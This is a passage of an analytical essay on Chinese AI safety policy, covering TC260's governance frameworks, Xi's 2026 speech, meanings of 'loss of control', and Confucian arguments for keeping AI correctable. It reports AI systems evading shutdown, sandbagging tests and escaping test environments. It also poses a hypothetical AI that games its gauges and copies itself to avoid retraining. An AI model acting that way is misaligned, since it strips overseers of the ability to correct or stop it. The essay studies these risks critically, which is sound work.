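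The memo is a useful collection of statements, and it makes it hard to argue that nobody in China worries about catastrophe. It is weaker evidence of what China will do, because MIRI chose encouraging statements without comparing them with official calls for faster adoption, and because a government that is willing to discuss governance has committed to very little. The memo also says CnAISDA was founded in June 2025, four months after the launch that Singer and colleagues describe.

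In the quoted statements, officials speak of human control, global rules and Pandora's box, and only scholars, such as Zeng and Yao, speak of extinction or existential risk. This fits the idea that scholars first warn of the danger and officials then adopt a milder version of the warning. None of the statements contains the slogan, so it can hardly be the only way to raise the subject.

### Is the framing Chinese?

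If the way Chinese experts talk about AI risk grew out of Chinese culture, foreigners might misread it, and tests developed abroad might not suit it. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) gives reasons to think culture matters. It compares the 2019 Governance Principles with the guidelines an EU expert group published the same year. The two lists look alike, but the Europeans wrote that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese asked developers to eliminate prejudice as far as possible. The Europeans also required transparency, where the Chinese asked for continuous improvement. The paper traces the European requirements to the Enlightenment and to fear of state abuse, and the Chinese goals to a Confucian trust in virtuous government.

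Fung and Etienne are persuasive about tone but say less about catastrophe. They write that China approaches AI by asking what it is doing now, not what it might become, yet the 2019 principles end with a call for research on the risks of more advanced AI. They discuss fairness and privacy at length but only list safety among the aims that both sides share. They conclude that the two lists are complementary and "universal in their core", partly because AI researchers everywhere learn the same science.

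In *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong, the philosopher who proposed AI for *datong*, argues that people with bad intentions can use respect for local culture to escape an ethical demand. They may claim that the culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or holds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. Fung and Etienne come close to supplying such an excuse when they write that Chinese citizens readily accept full state access to their personal data, though they cite surveys of trust in government.

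A company could use the same excuse to avoid testing for catastrophic risks, since Fung and Etienne also report that the Chinese public has had little interest in thinking about existential risk. But a pathogen is no less infectious because the public isn't worried about it, and some Chinese people, including Yao and Xue, do worry.

Foreigners can also use culture as an excuse, by treating cooperation with China as hopeless. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng and colleagues from Cambridge and Beijing disputed that view in a 2020 paper. According to CSER, the Cambridge center that studies existential risk, they were concerned that talk of an AI race often goes with a belief in "fundamental and irresolvable differences" between regions. They argued that misunderstanding damages trust more than people suppose, and that countries can agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the principles behind it.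 For instance, a Confucian and a Kantian could both support the same test of whether an AI will help someone make nerve gas.

Their own work is some evidence for this. The two men later chaired joint workshops that built on the paper, and then led the Wuzhen report. The third workshop was in December 2022, according to CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023). The result is hard to classify as either Chinese or foreign. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI since the late 2010s, before there were safety institutes to copy, but the institutional form and many of the remedies came from abroad. The slogan and the word "controllable" are the most local parts. If they help officials accept a sound test, the test's origin matters little.

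### Absorbing a concern without acting on it

Experts can easily fit new risks under the slogan, but that ease is also the main danger of this approach. If a scientist writes to a ministry about loss of control, the ministry can reply that its policy already requires AI to be controllable, thank the scientist and change nothing. Somebody would at least have had to refuse a demand that was new and unfamiliar.

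Something like this may have happened at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It belongs to CnAISDA, and two of its staff contributed to the Wuzhen report. Sixteen days after that report, CAICT published its own, which ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term. The newsletter also found that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety, and concluded that experts, not leaders, were driving the discussion there. Singer and colleagues similarly suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global talks.

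Defenders of the fourth view can reply that words usually come before rules. A young official who proposed a test for loss of control in 2018 might have sounded like a science fiction fan, but could now quote Xi in support. CAICT's ranking can also change, since under its own method the priority should rise as the technology matures, and CAICT recommends monitoring and technical preparation in the meantime. But this method, like Yang and colleagues' plan to save laws for the last stage of a danger, may bring action too late to prevent irreversible harm.

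Acharya judges whether localization has gone beyond words by whether an institution has taken on new tasks and created new tools for them. By that measure, the experts have had some success in diplomacy. CnAISDA gives China a body that can talk to foreign safety institutes outside the UN, and its founders can use that position to press for more at home. In its first months, though, it brought no new power to test or stop a Chinese model.

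Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have a legal "safety valve", according to AI Safety in China. Citing scientists' warnings about superintelligence, he proposes giving it the authority to suspend the development or use of a specific high-risk technology under strict conditions. This goes well beyond asking for controllable AI, because it would make the State Council responsible for stopping such a technology. But Zhou would add the power only after China passes a comprehensive AI law, and he concedes that Chinese legal scholars don't yet agree that the country needs one.

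## What official texts under the slogan say about catastrophe

China has no comprehensive AI law yet, so its fullest official account of how AI could cause a catastrophe is in a voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee that also drafted the chatbot standard, published the framework in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. The new versions changed the list of dangers a good deal but hardly changed the slogan.

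Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the Framework is not binding law, but that regulators can measure a company against it and a company that follows it may win more trust from its users (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as a roadmap for standards. Adding a danger to the Framework therefore does not stop any model, but it gives the people who write standards a topic to work on.

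TC260 put both halves of the slogan, 以人为本 and 智能向善, in the introduction to version 1.0 of its Framework. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, likewise describes the document as promoting a people-centered approach. The official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents versions 1.0 and 2.0 as ways of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 3.0 keeps 以人为本 but replaces the second half with 向上向善, "upward and toward good", the phrase from the content rules for algorithms and chatbots. Although the new wording comes from rules about content, version 3.0 has far more than version 1.0 about machines that disobey.

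### 2024 and 2025: a danger still to come

TC260 covered both weapons and loss of control in the first version of its framework, whose English text was reprinted by SESEC, a European standards office in China, as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The committee warns that AI could enable people without expertise to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It asks developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of their training data.

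This meets the four-part definition of catastrophic-risk content. TC260 names the danger, explains that AI would supply the skill an amateur lacks, sets a measure, and assigns it to developers. The measure is weak, though, because it includes no check on whether it worked. A developer could delete every passage on nerve agents from the training data and still release a model that can work out how to make one from ordinary chemistry textbooks.

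The 2025 chatbot standard leaves out the earlier warning about weapons and self-copying AI, perhaps because the Framework already covered both. But the Framework has less force, and a company can neglect it without missing its launch date.

Version 1.0 is less practical about loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The committee classed this as an ethical risk, alongside the risk that AI would upset the traditional social order. Its technical remedy for ethical risks was emergency controls on AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Such controls are sensible, but shutting down an AI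 in one ministry would do little about a system that had already copied itself to servers elsewhere.

The Framework set no threshold but suggested one for later. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) explains that TC260 sorted risks by type, not severity, but suggested future rules for systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reach a level that the authorities would set, without proposing the level itself. AI Safety in China still judged the Framework's treatment of risks from the most advanced AI substantial, which is fair for a first attempt by a committee that mostly deals with cybersecurity.

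Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, goes further on both dangers. TC260 explained that developers train models on very broad data, some of which may contain the basic science of weapons of mass destruction. If terrorists could get that knowledge from a model, existing weapons controls might stop working. Sheehan and Singer saw the new version as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

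TC260 added to its description of loss of control that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, the CAC later published an expert interpretation on its website that explained this principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development.

The leap is the most important addition because it undermines any plan to wait and see, including the one that CAICT's ranking of loss of control implied two months later. Waiting makes sense if AI improves gradually and each new model gives some warning of the next. But if ability can jump, a model might be harmless at one assessment and impossible to correct by the next.

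Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Its other measures cover a system's whole life cycle. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists examples such as being able to restore an earlier version of a model during development, checking outside tools before deployment, and keeping logs during operation. These would help engineers recover from an ordinary fault. Restoring an earlier version would help much less against a leap in intelligence, because it works only if the new version has not yet acted outside the laboratory.

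Leaders had not necessarily adopted the committee's view. A speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it. That month the CAC and other departments issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by an agent, and they reserve the final decision for the user. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, though the word "operational" suggests an agent that deletes the wrong files more than one that seeks power.

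### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Senior leaders began to use the phrase in public in the summer of 2026. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. On 17 July, Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

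Xi (2026) began *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* with four questions, the first of which was how to get along with thinking machines. He then used the slogan, asking all countries to "take a people-centered approach" and develop AI "for the positive and for good", and set two goals for AI, shared prosperity and common security. He followed with four observations, in order, on growth and open source; safety; protecting the world's cultures; and global governance and help for the Global South.

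In the second observation, Xi called AI a trusted tool for humanity and asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". Right after this sentence, the strongest on human control, he told governments not to stretch the idea of national security too far or put one country's security above that of others. That is a familiar Chinese complaint about American limits on chip exports.

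Xi returned to the danger near the end, asking for precise and effective oversight and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not say what losing control would look like, who should notice it, or what they should then do. A head of state addressing foreign guests would rarely go into such detail, so the omission is weak evidence of indifference.

His numbers are better evidence of his priorities. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs, announced cooperation centers with six regional groups, and valued China's core smart-economy industries at a trillion yuan or more. He also offered 30 countries an AI-powered system that warns of dangerous weather. It was the only early-warning system he named and gave a figure for, while the one for AI itself had no budget, deadline or assigned builder.

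#### How specialists read it

Rebecca Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina forum that the explicit reference to loss of control (失控) was new. Xi had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January, but she knew of no earlier case in which he applied it to AI. She thought he probably meant AI systems that misbehave, but doubted that this meant he was worried about alignment as AI safety researchers use the term. She cited the *Qiushi* essay as a sign that the Party may be moving toward a broader idea of human control.

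Arcesati sees the distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生) as a possible clue to a more technical concern. Inherent risks might come from how developers build a model and not only from how people use it. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group also picked out the phrase, mainly because of its prominence. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing, so Lu sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift".

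The clue is weaker than it looks, because both terms come from TC260's classification and cover many kinds of risk. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), inherent risks include models that deceive their testers, but also false answers, biased data, leaks of personal information and foreign governments cutting off chip supplies. Secondary risks include AI that escapes human control, but also effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. An official could therefore take both kinds of risk seriously while working only on privacy.

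Lu attributes the shift to China's position in the AI race. When Chinese models lagged behind, officials thought regulating applications was enough and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Now that the models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead on AI has to show foreign audiences that it shares their worries. Lu leaves open whether officials will act on what they say, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. This explanation does not depend on the slogan. Outsiders can test it by checking whether official concern keeps rising as Chinese models improve, even if the official vocabulary stays the same.

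MIRI reads the speech more alarmingly, as a warning that AI could escape human control. Its memo quotes the passage on forestalling loss of control but omits some words from the middle, including "for the positive, for good and for humanity", the second half of the slogan. In the full text, Xi asks for AI to develop for good and then, in the next sentence, for measures against loss of control. He doesn't explain either request in terms of the other, but he plainly saw no conflict between them.

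Xi used the phrase about human control again in Washington that September. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. China's foreign ministry had dismissed an American executive's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". As Xi uses the phrase, keeping AI under human control is compatible with building it as fast as possible, which many people who fear loss of control would consider the central mistake.

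### Version 3.0: from scenario to incident report

Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in *AI Safety in China* on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and the use of AI in biology. TC260 released version 3.0 four days later.

Much of the document comes from Xi. The committee opens by repeating his description of the new technological age almost clause for clause, and promises to look for answers to his four questions. The principle on preventing loss of control repeats his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ends with his words about AI always being under human control. Within two months, a sentence from a diplomatic speech was in the document that Chinese standards writers consult.

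TC260 also went beyond Xi in several places. The preface describes AI that has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and master. The first chapter uses the term "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) and calls for active research into shared rules for dealing with them. Version 1.0 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights, and the equivalent sentence in version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development.

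The most striking addition is a box on unintended autonomous behavior. TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and that rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behavior may allow AI to evade human intervention and casts doubt on safety tests.

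The danger described in 2024 was a future AI that became self-aware and wanted power. By 2026 it was a system with an ordinary task that treats the off switch as an obstacle. This is a much better account of how control could fail, because it does not require consciousness or ambition and engineers can try to reproduce it. It also covers a machine whose users mean well, which is the case that the phrase "AI for good" suits least. TC260 gives another example in its passage on cyberattacks, where an agent with a legitimate goal breaks the rules and attacks a computer system without being told to.

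However, the account does not describe a full path to catastrophe. A model that disables one shutdown script is alarming, but an engineer can still unplug the server. A lasting loss of human control would also require the system to survive outside its owner's computers, evade later attempts to remove it, and gain enough power over things people depend on. The passages on self-improvement and intrusion into outside systems describe parts of that path, but TC260 does not connect them.

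Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework sets out duties more clearly than before. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), governments are to improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies must build safety into every step from a product's design to its retirement. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft the Framework, described three layers of assessment: the company tests itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators make spot checks. Testing should continue as the technology changes.

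Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology center, is open about the gaps and wants regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and weak guardrails. The guardrail tests are relevant to catastrophe because they could cover requests for help with a pathogen. They would not catch a model that behaves well because it detects the test, which is the problem TC260 describes in the box.

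The Framework also leaves the question of priorities unsettled. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Hu Jintao's people-centered doctrine ranked development in much the same way. A drafter may see no contradiction, since safe AI is easier to sell, but a company whose best model has just failed a safety test will want to know which comes first. Wen Yuheng's answer, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), is a "dynamic balance", with stricter measures where the risk is higher. This is reasonable as long as someone has decided how high a risk must be before a company has to stop.

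### The texts against the four-part definition

The table applies the definition of catastrophic-risk content to the three Frameworks, the agent guidelines and the speech.

| Text | Danger | How it could arise | Measure or threshold | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction; AI that competes with humans for control | AI gives amateurs expert skills; AI gathers resources and copies itself | Keep weapons data out of training; register systems above a level to be set later | Developers, for training data |
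| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | The same two dangers | Terrorists draw on a model's knowledge; AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence | Grading principles; return to an earlier version | Different parties at each stage of a system's life |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control", not necessarily catastrophic | Improper behavior by an agent | Discover, intervene, block and recover | Developers; users keep the final decision |
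| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Loss of control | Not described | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | "We", meaning all countries |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | "Catastrophic risks"; AI that escapes control; cyberattacks that nobody ordered | A model evades shutdown, hides its abilities or breaks out of a test to finish a task | Grading by setting, intelligence and scale; repeated tests; early warning and emergency response | Companies at every step; governments for rules and monitoring |

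The clearest progress is in the third column. TC260 first sketched a power-seeking machine and later described specific behavior that testers have seen. The fourth column changed less. Version 3.0 grades a risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, which is more useful than an ungraded list. But neither its principles nor the officials' explanations specify a test result that would require a company to stop training a model or keep it in the laboratory.

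Scale is a poor guide to that decision. A model with a hundred users could help one of them design a pathogen, and an unreleased model has no public users. TC260 lists intelligence separately, so a regulator could give a little-used but very capable system a high grade. But a regulator who added up the scores for all three dimensions might rank it below a popular shopping assistant.

Read strictly, the definition of catastrophic-risk content covers all three Frameworks, though version 1.0 is stronger on weapons than on loss of control. It doesn't cover the speech, because Xi did not describe how control could fail. A leader can reasonably leave that detail to a technical committee. But anyone who quotes only the speech will underestimate how much Chinese experts have worked out. Much less of the Framework is binding on companies than people will assume if they quote it alone.

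### What "loss of control" means

All these texts use the same Chinese word, 失控 (loss of control), but its meaning varies. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua University (CISS), concluded that Chinese literature had no definition of the term for AI. Writers generally treat loss of control as the opposite of control, so the meaning depends on what they think control is.

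That conclusion is slightly too strong. In a January 2021 guide to AI ethics, TC260 had described "loss-of-control risk" as AI whose behavior and effects go beyond what its developers, makers and operators had planned, understood or could control. But this description is so broad that it might cover harmless unexpected behavior, and the later texts do not rely on it.

Tsinghua CISS distinguishes two dimensions. The first is that a thing no longer works according to set rules or human wishes, and the second is that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. One can happen without the other. Suppose, for example, that a power company lets an AI agent balance a province's electricity grid.

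In one version of the story, the agent disables the engineers' shutdown script and copies itself to other servers. It no longer does what people want, and if nobody can remove the copies, people can no longer manage it either. In another version, the agent follows every command, but the engineers have not run the grid by hand for ten years and approve whatever it proposes. People have lost much of their control even though the machine works as intended. In a third version, the engineers are skilled and the agent is obedient, but Chinese officials would still call the technology "not controllable" because the model belongs to a foreign company that could withdraw it at any time.

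Official texts contain all three ideas. The shutdown box in version 3.0 is about a machine that people cannot correct, and TC260 uses "controllability" there alongside "interruptibility". The rule that users of agents keep the final decision and the *Qiushi* essay are both about the human role. The Framework's passage on foreign countries cutting off chips and software is about dependence on suppliers outside China. On 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, added a related fear, of a powerful machine under someone else's control, when he warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

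TC260 also uses 失控 ("loss of control") still more loosely. In version 2.0, it warned of "loss of control" over knowledge about weapons, meaning that dangerous information spreads to the wrong people. In version 3.0, it used the word for a single malfunctioning warehouse robot. Counting uses of the word would therefore overstate how often Chinese officials write about AI escaping human direction.

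By contrast, "controllable" is easy to read too much into. Officials also apply the stock phrase "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" to databases and microchips, so reading it as a reference to loss of control over AI needs support from the surrounding sentences. AI Safety in China once read the phrase that way in an early 2025 essay on national security. That may be right, since the essay dealt with AI's power to reshape civilization.

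Writers in English have a similar problem. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI for deceptive behavior, examined definitions from AI and from fields such as aviation and nuclear power in a report summarized in its *All Governances Papers*. It proposed three grades of loss of control (LoC), "Deviation", "Bounded LoC" and "Strict LoC", based on how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. Only "Strict LoC" would reliably count as catastrophic here. The runaway warehouse robot would be a deviation, and the grid agent with copies on other servers could be bounded or strict, depending on whether engineers eventually get rid of it.

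Chinese drafters could adopt such grades without changing the slogan, and doing so would make their principle much easier to apply. At present, a company can report that it has "prevented loss of control" because its warehouse robots have emergency brakes. With grades, it would have to specify which kind of loss of control it had prevented.

The Tsinghua glossary also holds that control requires both an accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct its course. On that view, people start to lose control when a model hides its abilities during a test, well before it disobeys an order. Engineers who are misled about what the model can do have no reason to use the off switch, even if it works.

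Xi's own meaning is hard to determine. Arcesati's reading fits the words best, because "forestall loss of control" follows a remark about the staggering speed of AI's progress, which has little to do with chip supplies. It is still unclear whether he meant a faulty agent in a bank or the end of human rule. TC260 repeated his words next to a passage about agents, which gave officials a working interpretation closer to the faulty agent.

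### What an unchanged slogan can explain

The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 used the slogan but did not mention biological weapons or explain how control of AI might fail. Less than a year later, TC260 published a Framework under the same slogan that did both. This contradicts a strong form of the official view, that the slogan produces such content by itself, and a strong form of the sceptical view, that the slogan keeps it out.

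The slogan stayed the same between versions 2.0 and 3.0, so it cannot explain the changes on its own. Several other things changed in that time. AI agents learned to carry out much longer tasks. In July 2026 agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reports. Xi gave his speech, and Chinese scientists kept warning officials. The box on unintended behavior reads like a response to incidents of this kind, while the principle on human control clearly follows Xi.

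The change in the slogan's second half from 智能向善 to 向上向善 can't show whether the wording leads officials to write more about catastrophe. Xi's speech contained both the new phrase and the new emphasis on control, so nobody can separate their effects. TC260 has also never issued a Framework without the slogan for comparison.

It is just as hard to test whether the slogan caused delay. TC260 might have described shutdown evasion in 2025 if its drafters had spent less time on social benefit and public order, or it might have waited until 2027 without a phrase that made safety sound patriotic. According to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), leading companies helped draft version 2.0, and their interests could have slowed the work or sped it up regardless of the wording of the introduction.

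Drafting records could partly show whether the slogan affected these texts, but TC260 would have to release the comments on successive drafts and name the people who asked for each change. If a biologist used the words "people-centered" to win the argument for the weapons passage, the slogan helped. If a drafter removed a test for dangerous abilities because it did not sound like AI for good, the slogan did harm. If the comments discuss only incidents, costs and Xi's speech, the slogan probably made no difference.

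## Whether harmony can guide conduct toward a machine that may escape control

Chinese writers describe AI both as a tool and as something people should live in harmony with. In Shanghai, Xi called it a trusted tool, and Wen Ping insists in a *Qiushi* essay that it stay one. The Ethical Norms of 2021 call for harmony between humans and machines, which suggests something closer to a partner, since people don't seek harmony with a tool. Some scholars hold both views. Luo and Li, in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI's rise from tool to collaborator to "quasi-subject", but still want it to be safe, reliable and controllable.

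Whether people treat AI as a tool or a partner hardly matters for a translation app, but it matters a great deal once a system can resist correction. Suppose that an AI system manages a city's reservoirs, and engineers discover that it has learned to keep the gauges looking normal instead of keeping the water safe. They decide to retrain it, and it objects. If AI is a tool, the objection is a fault, but if AI is a partner, the objection may be good advice that the engineers should hear out. Now suppose that the system copies itself to another server to avoid the retraining. Engineers who think of it as a tool will delete the copy at once, while those who think of it as a partner may stop to ask whether they have the right, which could give the system time to make more copies.

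Mencius suggests a way to treat AI as a partner without losing control of it. He told King Xuan of Qi that if a ruler had serious faults and ignored repeated warnings, ministers from the ruler's own family should replace him, while other ministers should leave. A Confucian who wants AI to remain correctable has to give it the role of the unrelated minister, who may object or decline a task but may not take over. The reservoir system stays within that role when it argues against the retraining, but not when it copies itself.

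### From harmony to precaution

One can build a Confucian case for precaution from the account of harmony in the work of Chenyang Li and Kam-por Yu:

1. Harmony is a relation among different parties who adjust to one another, and none of whom overpowers the rest.
2. A machine that people cannot correct does not adjust to them.
3. If the machine is also very powerful, people have to do all the adjusting, and they cannot end the arrangement.
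4. Building such a machine therefore destroys the conditions for harmony.
5. People have a duty to preserve those conditions.
6. So they should not build a machine that is both very powerful and beyond correction.

This argument does not require the machine to be conscious, hostile or badly used. It therefore covers a system with an aim that nobody chose, which is the case "AI for good" handles worst.

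Premise 2 is too strong. Yan Ying could only advise the duke of Qi, not correct him, but the duke could still choose to listen. A machine might do the same. A safer version of the premise is that a machine beyond correction adjusts to people only if it chooses to, and that they have no remedy if it stops. This weakens the conclusion, because building the machine would then put harmony at risk but not be certain to destroy it. The risk is still a good reason for precaution because the loss would be permanent.

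The argument may also count against full human control, which is not mutual adjustment either. Someone who considers the machine a party to the harmony might therefore conclude that people should control it less.

The best answer treats harmony as a relation among people, and the machine as something that can support or ruin that relation, like a dam above two villages. The villagers can negotiate over when to open the gates, and each village can compromise, but only while someone can still move the gates. On this reading, AI stays a tool, as the people-centered approach requires, and harmony explains why people must be able to control it.

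Confucians can add a duty to prepare early. The maxim 居安思危, "in times of safety, think of danger", appears in the *Zuozhuan*, which also contains Yan Ying's soup analogy. In 562 BCE the duke of Jin offered his minister Wei Jiang half of a gift of bells and musicians. He credited Wei's advice with bringing peace with neighboring peoples and making relations among the lords as harmonious as music. Before accepting, Wei quoted the maxim and explained that those who think of danger prepare for it, and those who prepare avoid disaster. Wei gave this warning in a time of harmony, and for AI it implies that engineers should practice shutting systems down while the systems still respond to commands.

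Chinese leaders quote the maxim often, about many kinds of danger, so it supports preparing for loss of control only after someone has persuaded them that this danger is real.

Duties to ancestors and descendants are more specific. Mencius called having no descendants the worst of three ways to fail one's parents, so he excused the legendary ruler Shun for marrying without telling his parents. Without descendants, nobody would continue the family's sacrifices to its ancestors. Human extinction would end every family line, and so would wrong the dead as well as the living and the unborn. This gives Confucians a reason for alarm that people who count only the welfare of the living do not have.

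The duty applies better to extinction than to loss of control, though. A machine could keep every family fed and every family line going for thousands of years while it made all the important decisions. That outcome would still be wrong under the argument from mutual adjustment, so a Confucian needs both the duty and that argument.

### Thresholds, accommodation and wise rule

Critics can object that harmony provides no rule for when to stop. If a new model evaded shutdown in three tests out of a thousand, a laboratory head who reasons from harmony would know that the three cases matter, but not whether three is too many.

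The same is true of most moral ideas. A drug regulator can't work out from "do no harm" how many cases of liver damage to accept. The laboratory can at least work out from harmony what to measure, which is whether people can still correct the system, and others can then set the limit. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, wants institutions that set safety thresholds, plan for the worst case and build in backups, so that AI never has a "Chernobyl accident". Weng also wants to block risks that one generation passes to the next, such as energy consumption and "ethical debt". Weng starts from "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the Party's term for planning from the worst outcome. The reply to the critics therefore works only if somebody brings in ideas from outside the theory of harmony.

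A more serious worry is that people who value harmony will look for ways to live with a dangerous machine when they should refuse to build it. Bing Song, whom Di Toro quotes, wants foundational values to address other forms of existence, "including perhaps even 'conscious' machines". Once people think a machine may deserve moral consideration, refusing to create it or switching it off begins to look like prejudice.

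Confucians still have good grounds for refusal. In the *Analects*, Confucius's disciple Youzi warns against pursuing harmony for its own sake without regulating it by ritual. Wang and Zhang, in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, argue that scientists should not do everything in AI that they can. They support this with traditional principles, including 以人为本 (“people-centered”), the first half of the official slogan, and guiding technique by the Way. They also want forward-looking assessments before anyone commits to a project.

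This shows that someone who values harmony can refuse, but the critics worry about what such people will tend to do. Timing is also a problem for harmonization, because people usually learn to adjust to each other by living together. With a machine that may escape control, they have to decide how to act before the relationship begins.

The most distinctively Confucian objection comes from the idea that the wisest should rule. In the classics, the ruler Yao passed over his own son and gave the throne to Shun, because Shun was the better man. If a machine becomes wiser than any official, this idea seems to give Confucians a reason to hand it the government.

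Chen argues that AI has no body and feels no pain, so it cannot understand *ren* (仁), the humaneness that Confucians expect of a ruler, and would be clever without being wise. *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* (2024) similarly concludes, from humanist premises, that robots cannot be ethical subjects and that human beings bear full responsibility for AI. But engineers might one day build machines with vulnerable bodies, as some Chinese philosophers propose, and a machine with no moral standing could still end up running a ministry. Chen does not treat the lack of a body as protection, and warns that if machines woke up and turned against people, people would find them very hard to resist.

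The story of Yao and Shun contains a better answer. Yao tested Shun by marrying two daughters to him and giving him offices to run, and Shun then assisted Yao for 28 years. Mencius denied that Yao could give the realm away, because Heaven had to grant it and the people had to accept. He also defended the overthrow of a ruler who became a tyrant. A machine might pass the trial and win the people's consent, but it would fail the requirement that people be able to remove a ruler if nobody could ever remove it. This reply holds whether or not the machine has feelings. It does allow people to hand over a great deal of power that they could take back, which is safe only while they keep the skill to do so.

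### Should a machine learn human feelings?

Several Chinese philosophers and scientists who have written about superintelligence disagree about whether a machine becomes safer as it becomes more like a person. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks it becomes more dangerous. *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (Zhao 2019) attributes the danger to self-consciousness rather than ability. A machine that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake it with new rules, and if it also invented a language as powerful as a human one, it could do anything it wanted. The worst case would be a machine that learned human desires, emotions and values, which Zhao sees as the source of all hostility.

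In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding summarizes another essay in which Zhao calls superintelligence an existential risk. The title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made the subject famous. Zhao sets three conditions for safety. First, people need almost unlimited energy, so that they and the machines do not compete for it. Second, engineers should build in a kind of bomb that destroys any AI system that tries to change its own program. Third, the world needs a new politics, which Zhao calls *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", after the ancient Chinese idea of one order that includes everyone.

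The bomb sets a real threshold, which is rare in this literature. Anyone can understand the event that triggers it, and the response is automatic. But it has two faults as an engineering plan. AI systems already help to write and train their successors, so a strict version would go off constantly. A system clever enough to remake itself might also disarm the bomb first.

Qin Zizhong adds in *人工智能的心智及其限度* that Zhao defines self-consciousness only in humans and does not show how a machine would acquire it or how to test for it. This is a practical problem, because a regulator who waited for signs of self-consciousness would have ignored the shutdown incidents that TC260 described in 2026.

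Yi Zeng takes nearly the opposite view from Zhao. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, Zeng says that people cannot simply compare superintelligence to any earlier tool. It might be "superaltruistic" or "super-malevolent", and even a small difference between its goals and human values could become catastrophic. The main way to teach AI values today is to have people rate a model's answers and then reward the better ones in training. Zeng expects this method to fail for superintelligence. Zeng's ideal is a machine that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own.

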